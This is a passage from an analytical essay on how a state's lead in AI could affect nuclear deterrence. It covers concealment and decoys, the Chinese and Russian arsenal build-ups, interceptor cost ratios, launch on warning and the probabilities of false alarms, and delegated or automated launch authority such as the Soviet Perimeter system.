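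More data can make the tracking problem easier. If the satellite photographed the trucks every second, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour would move only 11 metres between pictures, so trucks 100 metres apart could not be confused. But the hider can interrupt the tracking by moving the trucks out of view. If ten identical trucks drove into a tunnel and came out in a different order, no computer, however fast, could identify the one carrying the missile from the pictures alone.

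Geist's case for deception is therefore stronger than his case from complexity. The United States might do the calculations well enough for practical purposes and still be unable to tell a real launcher from nine good decoys.

Lin also argues that a state whose launchers were becoming easier to find would look for new ways to hide them. When radar exposed bombers, air forces began flying low and dropping strips of metal foil that filled the enemy's screens with false echoes. The state that is hiding can test each new trick against its own weapons, while the attacker often discovers it only during the attack.

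A drawback of deception is that the hider's own leaders cannot check whether it has worked. Geist and Blumenthal quote the strategist Paul Bracken's remark that it is "hard to prove it will really work". A Chinese general could report that his decoys had fooled every Chinese test, and Xi might reasonably wonder whether they would fool an American system that nobody in China had seen. But Xi can count his silos and submarines, which may be one reason why governments with good hiding places still want larger arsenals.

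### China's build-up

China has gone further with expansion than any other nuclear state. The Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 400 warheads in 2022 and the low 600s in 2024. In its latest report, which Erickson (2025) dates to 23 December 2025, the Pentagon found that production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

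China has about 620 warheads and would have to add between 76 and 95 a year to reach 1,000 by then. Kristensen and colleagues think it has enough nuclear material for about that many, but would need to produce more to go much further. Past American forecasts are a reason for caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice what the Pentagon reported that year.

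China has also built places to put the warheads. Since March 2020 it has dug the 320 desert silos and begun 30 more in the mountains for older liquid-fuelled missiles. It is fitting its six missile submarines with a longer-range missile and building more submarines, including a new class. Not all of this is ready for use. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not open properly. Covers appeared over more than 30 silos in one field that spring, probably for repairs.

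Scholars disagree about why China is expanding its arsenal. Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Trøan argue that American strategy is driving the expansion, because better missile defences, conventional precision weapons and sensors have made Chinese planners doubt that enough of their force would survive. Tong Zhao, another specialist on China's nuclear policy, sees more political motives; according to Semafor, he thinks China expanded its arsenal largely because it believed its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that its broader aim is to undermine American confidence. Some American officials believe that China wants to match the United States, although even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the American stockpile.

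Fear for survivability fits China's submarines and remote desert silos, but not its apparent interest in warheads of less than 10 kilotons for regional missiles, which would be more useful in a limited war over Taiwan. Zhao's explanation covers the whole build-up more easily, which also makes it harder to test. The two explanations overlap, since a force that could survive an attack would also reduce American confidence.

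Fear for survivability was probably a major cause of the build-up, but the public evidence can't show that it was the main one. If Fravel, Hiim and Trøan are right, China should build faster when American sensors improve and might slow down if they stopped improving. If Zhao is right, China might keep building anyway. Neither explanation depends on AI. China started building the silos in 2020, and its warhead production slowed in 2024 while American AI was advancing quickly.

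### Russia after New START

Russia can expand faster than China because it already has spare warheads. Kristensen and colleagues count about 1,796 Russian strategic warheads on missiles or at bomber bases and another 810 in storage. New START's expiry in February 2026 left Russia and the United States without a treaty limit on their strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. Russia's heavy SS-18 missiles were built to carry ten warheads each, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that they carry only five, a limit Russia adopted to comply with the treaty.

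Kristensen and colleagues say Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. The 810 warheads in storage would allow an increase of about 45 per cent, so a larger one would require new warheads. Loading warheads onto bombers would take hours or days, onto submarines months, and onto land-based missiles several years. Putin plans to decide in 2027 whether Russia will keep observing the old limits, and Washington has rejected his offer of mutual restraint.

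These extra warheads would do little to help Russia's forces survive an attack. Doubling the number on a silo missile gives the attacker no more silos to hit, and each hit destroys twice as many warheads. Russia could load its bombers fastest, but they are also the easiest weapons to destroy while on the ground. More warheads would help most on submarines. Russia now has about 54 warheads for each of its 13 ballistic missile submarines, and 60 per cent more would give a single surviving submarine about 87. That could overwhelm a missile defence, but only if the submarine had stayed hidden.

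Russia could probably protect itself sooner with decoys for its existing mobile launchers than by building more launchers to give the attacker more targets. Its industry is struggling to replace the old launchers. The Sarmat missile, meant to succeed the SS-18, was due in 2018, and its test in May 2026 was its first known success in four years.

### When building more stops working

Pimpale judges arsenal expansion by its cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The leader must spend ten dollars on defence for every dollar the rival spends on missiles, so the rival can keep its deterrent by building more. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the leader would spend only ten cents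 for every dollar the rival spent, and expansion would be futile.

The example assumes one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale gives present American interceptors a 55 per cent chance of success, so the leader would need to fire four at each missile for a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. The rival could also add decoys. The table shows how much the leader would spend for each dollar the rival spent, assuming decoys cost $10,000 each and the defence cannot tell them from warheads.

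| Price of an interceptor | One shot per missile | Four shots per missile | Four shots, with two decoys per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $40 | $118 |
| $1 million | $1 | $4 | $12 |
| $100,000 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $1.18 |

Two cheap decoys would make expansion worthwhile again, even against the $100,000 interceptor. But if AI let the defence recognise the decoys, the leader would again spend 40 cents.

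Interceptors in orbit could avoid the problem by hitting a missile before it released its decoys. But at any moment, most would be over the wrong part of the earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be sure of destroying a single North Korean missile. At $100,000 each, 1,600 would cost $160 million. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000. By the same estimate, it could stop only about 60 such missiles fired together from one small area. It could stop more if they were fired from all over a large country, because more interceptors would be within reach.

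Pimpale's example also has the price falling a hundredfold, but he predicts that AI will cut costs only tenfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million. At that price, the leader breaks even with one shot and loses with four. His own evidence shows that a larger cut would be hard to achieve. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up 49 to 69 per cent of spending, and production and launch make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold cut, production and launch would also have to become three to five times cheaper, and for a hundredfold cut, 31 to 51 times cheaper.

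Production could become much cheaper, because much of the price of bought components covers design and testing. Pimpale mentions star trackers, instruments that measure which way a satellite is pointing. They can cost over $100,000, though their parts may cost only a few thousand. Mass production would also lower costs. A tenfold cut is therefore plausible, but a hundredfold cut would need more than cheap intellectual labour.

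The rival's costs would also have to stay high. If AI made missiles and interceptors cheaper by the same proportion, the ratio between their costs would not change. Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, much less time than it takes to build a missile defence. He expects Russia to depend on freely available models several years behind the best, so its costs would fall later.

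A rich leading state might not need a favourable cost ratio. The United States, with its much larger economy, could afford to spend four dollars for each Russian dollar, but it could not do the same against China for long. Counterforce strikes could also defeat an expansion, even without interceptors. To destroy a new silo in a known place, the attacker needs perhaps two additional accurate warheads, and AI might make those cheap. New mobile launchers and submarines are a better investment as long as they can hide, so a sensible rival would combine expansion with concealment.

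A threatened state could also add delivery systems that missile defences do not cover, as Russia is trying to do with Poseidon. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming strike reliable, partly because states can use such systems, decoys and random movement.

Time may be a bigger problem for the rival than money. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could acquire the means for a disarming strike in two to five years. China took more than five years from breaking ground on its desert silos to loading about a third of them. He accepts that a defender could produce tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but expects the leader to counter such defenses faster than the defender can invent new ones. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more optimistic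 about China because it could use the time it gained by hiding weapons and building more of them to improve its own AI. A state with no AI industry would benefit much less from that time.

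## Weighing launch on warning and early use in a crisis

A government needs years to build silos but can change its launch orders in a day. If it can't hide its missiles, it may plan to launch on warning, which means firing them while the enemy's warheads are still in flight, so that the warheads hit empty silos. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes a model in which no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles survive an American first strike, even if China fills all its new silos. Launch on warning could let China fire many of the others before they are destroyed.

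The option to launch on warning may deter an attack even if leaders never decide whether they would use it. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Reagan administration chose not to rely on launch on warning, but wanted to leave Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do. Even if a state that led in AI had located every Russian launcher, it would still risk retaliation if it attacked, because satellites could not show whether Russia's president would wait for the warheads to explode before launching.

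### From detection to launch order

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Infrared satellites can detect its hot exhaust within a minute or two of launch. Ground radars can detect it only after it rises above the horizon, and the first American warning radars, in the 1960s, gave about 15 minutes' notice. Officers then work out how many missiles are coming and where they are heading, and the leaders confer. If they decide to fire back, headquarters sends a coded order, which the crews check before launching. Each retaliatory missile then needs about a minute to get safely away from its silo.

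Postol (2024), a physicist who studies Russia's warning system, estimated how long Russia would need for each step. By his figures, it would take four to eight minutes from the leaders' decision until the missiles were safe. The table applies these delays to a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 10 minutes, and to a 30-minute flight with 15 minutes of radar warning.

| Step | 30-minute flight | 10-minute flight |
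|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Minute 1 to 2 | Minute 1 to 2 |
| Radars detect the missiles | Minute 15 | Minute 1 |
| Officers know their number and direction | Minute 16 | Minute 2 |
| Last moment to decide | Minute 22 to 26 | Minute 2 to 6 |
| Time to decide on the satellite warning alone | 20 to 24 minutes | 0 to 4 minutes |
| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 6 to 10 minutes | 0 to 4 minutes |

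Postol allows one to three minutes for the leaders' conference, which brings the full sequence to 7 to 13 minutes. Russia could fire in time against a 10-minute attack only if most steps went quickly. The longer flight gives leaders a real choice, but they lose more than half their time if they wait for the radars. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates that the American president would have at most 12 minutes. It also notes that he could not take back a launch order after learning the alarm was false.

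Leaders may have less time to react to an attack than their missile crews. Beijing is much closer to the sea than most of China's desert silos, so a missile launched from a submarine could hit the capital first. Chambers, Warden and colleagues studied the American side of this problem for Congress in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019) and considered an attack on national leaders the most worrying case.

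Some Chinese researchers fear that AI will shorten the timeline further. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one of them, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Faster American decisions wouldn't change missile flight times, so the table would stay the same, but they would give China's mobile launchers less time to move between a sighting and a strike, and China less chance to notice American preparations.

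### Russian practice

Soviet officials at first ruled out launch on warning because their warning systems were too poor, according to the National Security Archive. By the 1980s, the systems had improved and the option looked more realistic. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a leading critic of these plans, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy. President Putin's remarks at a conference in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia still plans to strike back on warning, but its war plans are secret.

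Russia has trouble checking a warning in time. Washington Monthly's *Russia’s Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) quotes Postol, who thinks Moscow could not assess a general attack before it had to respond. Podvig agrees that time is short but blames geography, because the radars confirm a launch too late.

In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the warning reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the Russians realised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. Russian officials later said the West had exaggerated the incident, but even if they were right, an attack arriving in 10 minutes would have left no such margin.

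In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) argued that keeping fewer missiles on alert would not reduce the danger of a mistaken launch. If the United States and Russia each cut their alert forces to about 500 warheads, Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike, and its leaders would feel the same pressure to fire quickly. By the same reasoning, a country whose lead in AI exposed Russia's mobile launchers would increase that pressure even if Russia kept its alert forces the same.

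### China's early-warning counterstrike

For decades China planned to retaliate only after an attack, so a few minutes' warning would have made no difference. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, thinks this approach is ending. The Pentagon says China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", a Chinese term that the Pentagon treats as a synonym for launch on warning.

China has had some Russian help with its warning system and has been building large radars since 2009. Gorgoń cites a count of at least seven. The Pentagon credited China with at least one warning satellite in 2019 and at least three in 2022, and Kristensen and colleagues report that the Pentagon's latest estimate is five. Gorgoń warns that with only three satellites, losing one could blind the whole network. Five would be safer, but an attacker would still have only a few satellites to hit.

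Chinese reports put the radars' range at about 4,000 kilometres. A warhead travelling at 7 kilometres a second covers that distance in about nine and a half minutes. If China took as long as Russia to complete the other steps, its leaders would have between half a minute and four and a half minutes to decide after radar confirmation. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) cites Kristensen's estimate that they would have only a couple of minutes.

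China's missile crews are practising launch on warning. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues do not know whether the unit's missiles were nuclear. A more relevant case is from December 2024, when China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, according to the Pentagon's latest report, cited by the Heritage Foundation. The Pentagon report also judges that the missiles in more than 100 of the new silos are very likely intended for an early-warning counterstrike.

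Experts disagree about how far China has moved toward launch on warning. In its December 2025 report, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon said China had made "progress on its attempts to achieve" the capability. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting the posture. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has the sensors, alert forces and command system for a rudimentary version but does not appear to have made the change. Kristensen and colleagues point out that quick-launch drills would also help crews who planned to disperse in a crisis or to fire only after the first explosions.

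Logan and Saunders' judgement fits the evidence best, because China's stored warheads would be useless in a 30-minute emergency. Regular warhead deliveries to the silo fields would be stronger evidence of a change than more satellites would be.

Chinese officials and military writers have also contradicted each other. In 2013 the Academy of Military Science wrote that China could fire once it was certain that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way. In 2019 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that launch on warning would violate China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University does not mention launch on warning but calls for high alert. In April 2026 the government described a counterstrike only for a case in which China "suffers a nuclear attack", which could mean launching before or after the warheads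 land.

### False alarms

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack in a given week is 1 in 10,000, and that the sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks but raise a false alarm in one week out of 1,000. Over 10 million such weeks, the sensors would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of the warnings would be real.

In general, if p is the chance of an attack, d the share of attacks that the sensors detect and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a warning means an attack is:

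pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Chance of an attack | False alarms 1 in 100 | False alarms 1 in 1,000 | False alarms 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

In a quiet week, the leaders in this example should assume that the warning is false. In a crisis, they might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 before any warning, and the same warning would then make them 91 per cent sure that an attack was under way. But if they had overestimated the danger, as the KGB did during Operation RYaN, and the true chance was still 1 in 10,000, the warning would be 91 per cent likely to be false.

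Sensors may also become less reliable in a crisis, because both sides hold more exercises, jam each other's signals and perhaps damage satellites. Suppose the chance of an attack was 1 in 100 before a warning arrived. If false alarms became ten times as common, the warning would mean an attack only half the time, and leaders who still trusted the old error rate would be far too confident. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) adds that people deciding within minutes, under stress and amid public hostility, may not reason well whatever the odds of an attack.

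Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected the false warning of 1983, used evidence that the formula leaves out. According to Shipler (2022), Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and Soviet radar showed nothing. He still put the odds that the attack was real at about 50-50. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. An officer facing a state that leads in AI could rely less on a small number of missiles as a sign of a false alarm, because such a state might begin an attack with a few accurate missiles aimed at command posts.

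The American military requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, usually satellites and radars. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in the same week about once in a million weeks. A warning from both would then be 99 per cent likely to be real, even if the chance of attack were 1 in 10,000, though requiring both would miss about 2 per cent of attacks. But if one in ten satellite false alarms also appeared on radar, perhaps because the same faulty software processed both signals, the likelihood that a warning from both was real would fall to about 50 per cent.

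China may be giving up some of this protection for speed. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found Chinese researchers using AI to merge readings from several sensors into one assessment. An officer who sees only that assessment can't tell whether two sensors agreed or one outweighed the other. Richter and Tom also cite a survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main concern was missed detections. Other Chinese experts have warned about false alarms. Outsiders don't know what confirmation China's leaders would demand.

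No confirmation rule is perfect. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction in which the American military acknowledges that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles, American commanders knowingly accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning. A rival facing attacks that could arrive in 10 minutes would be tempted to do the same with its nuclear warning.

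### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A government that expects an attack may strike first without waiting for warning of one. The economist Thomas Schelling described how two governments that both prefer peace could still end up at war. Each fears that the other will strike first, and each knows that the other has the same fear, which makes an attack seem more likely. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

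The temptation depends on two losses. Let F be the loss from striking first, S the loss from being struck first, and q the chance, in the government's own estimate, that the enemy will strike. Suppose that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. Waiting then costs qS on average, so striking first looks better when:

q > F/S

The losses in the table are invented. A rival whose weapons would not survive a first strike loses more from one, because it would have nothing left to bargain with. Its vulnerability also makes it much safer for the AI leader to strike first.

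| Government deciding | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival whose weapons would survive | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Rival whose weapons would not survive | 90 | 150 | 60% |
| AI leader facing the first rival | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| AI leader facing the second rival | 10 | 100 | 10% |

The rival's vulnerability lowers both thresholds, but lowers the leader's much more. Russian planners might reason that Washington would strike if it saw even a 10 per cent chance of a Russian attack, and raise their own estimate of q accordingly. A false alarm could then push that estimate past 60 per cent.

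The rival's case for striking first is still weak, because American submarines could retaliate after a Russian or Chinese attack. If the leader used small warheads and targeted only weapons, as Pimpale expects, the rival's loss from being struck first might be only 60. F/S would then be 1.5, and striking first would not be justified even if an attack were certain. Cheng cites a Chinese master's student, Song Minghang, who considered a Chinese first strike and found that American defences would stop all but a few missiles. Song concluded that China should keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

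The formula also leaves out less drastic choices. A frightened government would almost certainly send its launchers out of their garrisons or raise its alert level before firing. But the other side might mistake those steps for preparations to attack.

A rival could also fire one or a few nuclear weapons early to shock the leader into stopping. It would be more likely to do this if it was losing a conventional war and believed its nuclear forces would be attacked next. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the regime. Cheng finds that most Chinese experts who write on the subject still oppose first use, and she sees no evidence that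 China has rehearsed it. Russia dropped its own no-first-use pledge in 1993.

### When launch on warning would fail

A state that already has the sensors can adopt launch on warning quickly and cheaply. Russia could rely on it more heavily right away, and China could do so once it had put warheads on its missiles. Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote before China's recent progress that only the United States and Russia could respond before incoming weapons exploded. Pakistan and North Korea would have to build the kind of sensor network that China has been working on since 2009. Their enemies are also so close that many attacks would arrive too soon for the warning to help.

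The AI leader could attack a rival's warning system first. Warning radars are large and fixed, and Ukraine attacked some of Russia's with conventional weapons in 2024. Richter and Tom note that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so infrared satellites may miss them. The rival could treat the sudden loss of its sensors as an attack, but then a solar storm or a software fault during a crisis could start a nuclear war.

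Making nuclear weapons harder to find would reduce the need to launch on a warning that might be false. Chambers and colleagues argue that a state with survivable forces loses less by waiting out an attack, though they recommend that the United States keep the option of launching quickly. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that American presidents plan to decide on a response during an attack, without launching on warning. That policy suits a country with submarines at sea better than one whose enemy can find nearly all its nuclear weapons.

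AI could make warnings more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to remove false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or recognise a failing sensor. If such tools cut false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a warning in a quiet week would be real about 50 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent. Developers have recordings of test launches but not of a large nuclear attack, so they can't be sure how the software would handle one. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that the Pentagon was giving AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than other military uses.

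AI could also help the leader interfere with a rival's warning system. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack such a system outright, but thinks AI might find flaws that let an attacker confuse it, delay it or make officers distrust it. If tampering cut the share of attacks that the sensors detected from 99 to 50 per cent, launch on warning would fail in half of attacks before anyone made a decision. A rival that suspected tampering also could not trust the absence of a warning, and in a severe crisis it might launch without detecting an attack.

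## Weighing delegated and automated launch authority

Launch on warning requires a president or party chief who is alive, in contact with the missile crews and able to decide within minutes. A state far ahead in AI might kill that person with an accurate missile, or cut communications with crews whose weapons had survived. A rival can prepare for this by deciding in advance which people or automated systems may order retaliation.

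Predelegation authorizes subordinates to decide, under stated conditions, whether to use nuclear weapons. Under a standing order, the leader decides in advance what should happen, and subordinates only have to confirm that the conditions are met. In an automated launch, sensors and software check the conditions and fire the weapons without a further human decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Danger it mainly answers | New danger |
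|---|---|---|---|
| Predelegation | A subordinate, during the attack | Loss of communications | The subordinate misjudges the situation or exceeds his authority |
| Standing order | The ruler, before the attack | Loss of the ruler | The order doesn't fit what has happened |
| Automated launch | The ruler, by switching the system on; sensors do the rest | Lack of time | Sensors or software fail, and nobody questions them |

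Automation would save only one to three minutes. On Postol's figures for Russia, cutting out the leaders' conference would shorten the whole sequence from 7–13 minutes to 6–10. That might determine whether Russia could launch its silo-based missiles before an incoming missile arrived in 10 minutes, but it would also remove the only people who could question whether the alarm was real.

The three arrangements raise the share of surviving weapons that can fire, but they do not make launchers harder to find or increase the number that survive. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers to survive an attack. At that rate, about 30 of Russia's present 198 road-mobile launchers would survive. If half the surviving crews received orders, 15 would fire, and if predelegation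 raised the share to 90 per cent, 27 would. But if AI cut survival to 1 per cent, only about two launchers would be left, whoever had the authority to fire them. At most, delegation could help concealment by letting crews stay out of contact for longer.

### Authority in human hands

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, the United States delegated launch authority to commanders, who could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He also distinguishes the authority to launch from the physical ability. He writes that the military in both the United States and Russia held all the codes it needed for an all-out attack, contrary to public belief about the president's briefcase.

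Britain uses a standing order. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and each crew locks its letter in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The checks, which the historian Peter Hennessy has described, reportedly include listening for BBC radio. The letter can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, to hold fire, to place the submarine under an ally's command or to use his own judgement. The last option turns the standing order into predelegation. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so an enemy cannot learn how the submarines would respond if it killed the prime minister.

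A North Korean law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces, but it also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command system. This applies even if the attack is non-nuclear and Kim survives it. The purpose is fairly obviously to deter attacks on the leadership, since South Korea had by then spent years preparing to kill the North's leaders in a war. "Automatically" probably means that officers would carry out a standing order, as there is no public evidence that North Korea has the sensors a machine would need to do it. The law might deter an attack on Kim even if he has given his officers no such plan.

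How many people should hold the authority? Suppose each commander has a 20 per cent chance of surviving an attack with working links to some weapons, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake during a crisis. If their fates and their errors are independent, the figures are:

| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one can retaliate | Chance of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
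| 5 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 4.9% |

The first few commanders add a great deal of protection. Going from ten to 50 adds about 11 percentage points and makes a mistaken launch nearly five times as likely. However, the errors might not be independent, because a single false report that Moscow had been destroyed could reach every commander at once.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the best-known backup system, usually called Perimeter or the Dead Hand. Podvig's account of how it fits into the chain of command is the most careful one available:

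1. In peacetime the command system is physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. When sensors report an attack, the top leaders hold a conference call and may send a "preliminary command".
2. This command does not launch anything. It opens the channels that would carry a launch order, and it authorises at least one reserve command post to issue that order under certain conditions.
3. The reserve post checks for nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
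4. It also checks whether it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
5. If both conditions hold, the post can order a launch.
6. Rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order directly to individual silos, bypassing the headquarters in between.

Podvig uses the name Perimeter only for the rockets in the last step. Most other writers mean the whole arrangement.

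American intelligence watched a test of the relay on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, a simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed the launch order to a rocket at a test site in southern Russia. As that rocket flew, it relayed the order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. The two launches were 40 minutes apart. Blair wrote that in a real war the rockets could fire even truck-mounted missiles without help from local crews.

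Podvig accepts that missiles could launch without their crews. The dispute is over whether a person or a machine gives the order in the fifth step. Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, describes a small team that carries out mechanical procedures while the system itself forms the launch order. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes notes of an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. He said in December 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system and that nobody needed to push a button. RAND also treats it as automated. Podvig says that outsiders don't know how much freedom the reserve post's operators have, but that a fully automatic mode never operated.

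His main evidence is a Soviet document from 1985, described on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Communist Party, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. He is unlikely to have written this if the Soviet Union already had one. The Soviets could have added one later, and Korobushin was speaking seven years afterwards about what existed "right now". But the notes of his interview are not a transcript, and a general describing his own system to Americans had reason to make it sound formidable. Most likely, a few officers in a bunker would make the final decision, and machinery would do nearly everything before and after it.

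All these sources agree that the system stays off until a crisis. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set it off, he answered that it was not switched on. His answer is reassuring only in peacetime. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1 in 100 chance of falsely detecting explosions and an independent 1 in 100 chance of wrongly concluding that the leadership is lost. Both errors would occur together in 1 in 10,000 crises. If an enemy was already attacking the communications network with conventional weapons or hackers, the second condition might be met anyway, which would raise the risk to 1 in 100. RAND lists a false indication from the Dead Hand as one of three main ways an accidental nuclear war could begin.

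Valery Yarynich and a colleague named Zheleznyakov, who both worked on Perimeter, thought of it as a precaution against Soviet haste. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes *Wired* interviews in which they explained that a leader who was sure of retaliation would not need to fire on a doubtful warning, because he could activate the system and wait. The best argument for delegation is that it would let leaders avoid the two- or three-minute decisions that launch on warning requires. But this argument assumes that enough missiles would survive the wait. A Russian president who believed that American warheads were about to destroy every silo and launcher would gain nothing from a guaranteed launch order, because he would expect no missiles to be left to carry it out.

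The Soviet Union never explained its command procedures to the United States, according to Podvig, so Perimeter could have done little to deter an American attack on the leadership. Belyakov had seen this problem and proposed activating the automatic system in a crisis and notifying the adversary.

### Whether automated threats are more believable

A rival state might automate launch to deter an attack as well as to ensure retaliation. If a strike destroyed most of its weapons but spared its cities, its leaders would have good reason not to fire the few that remained, because the enemy could respond by destroying the cities too. An attacker might count on that restraint, but could not if a machine controlled the missiles.

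*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested a related idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Putin first warned NATO vaguely not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In a second version, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, either on his own decision or through an AI system that would fire automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Respondents learned that Western intelligence had confirmed the order. They then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support defying the threat.

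The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament, who read both kinds of explicit threat in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

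| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would fire | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

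No single advantage of automation appeared in all three groups. The public found the automated threat more believable in both experiments, but was clearly less willing to defy it only in the first. In that experiment, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept the decision. The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in either case, but were more inclined to back down when the threat was automated. Nine per cent of 117 is only ten or eleven people.

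Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with one, and that they may have thought it easier to justify giving way. Making the threat explicit had a larger and more consistent effect than automating it, so a ruler could get most of the benefit from an open threat without automation. An explicit threat raised the members of parliament's opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added 0.18. In the first public sample, an open threat from Putin raised the share who thought nuclear use was likely from 35 to 56 per cent.

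In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and note that a real adversary would have no confirmation that a launch system was automated, a difficulty the experiments assumed away. A state would not publish its launch software, because an enemy might find a flaw in it, and if automated threats work, every state has a reason to claim it has automated its launches even if it hasn't. They think even a partly believed claim could make an opponent hesitate.

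The experiments also concern an aggressor who wants to keep others out of a war he started. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of one's own forces is already more believable, so automation might add less credibility. The respondents were targets of the threat, so their answers help explain why a Russian president might be tempted to automate, but can't show whether he would accept the risk of an accident to do it.

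### Wargames with a vulnerable command system

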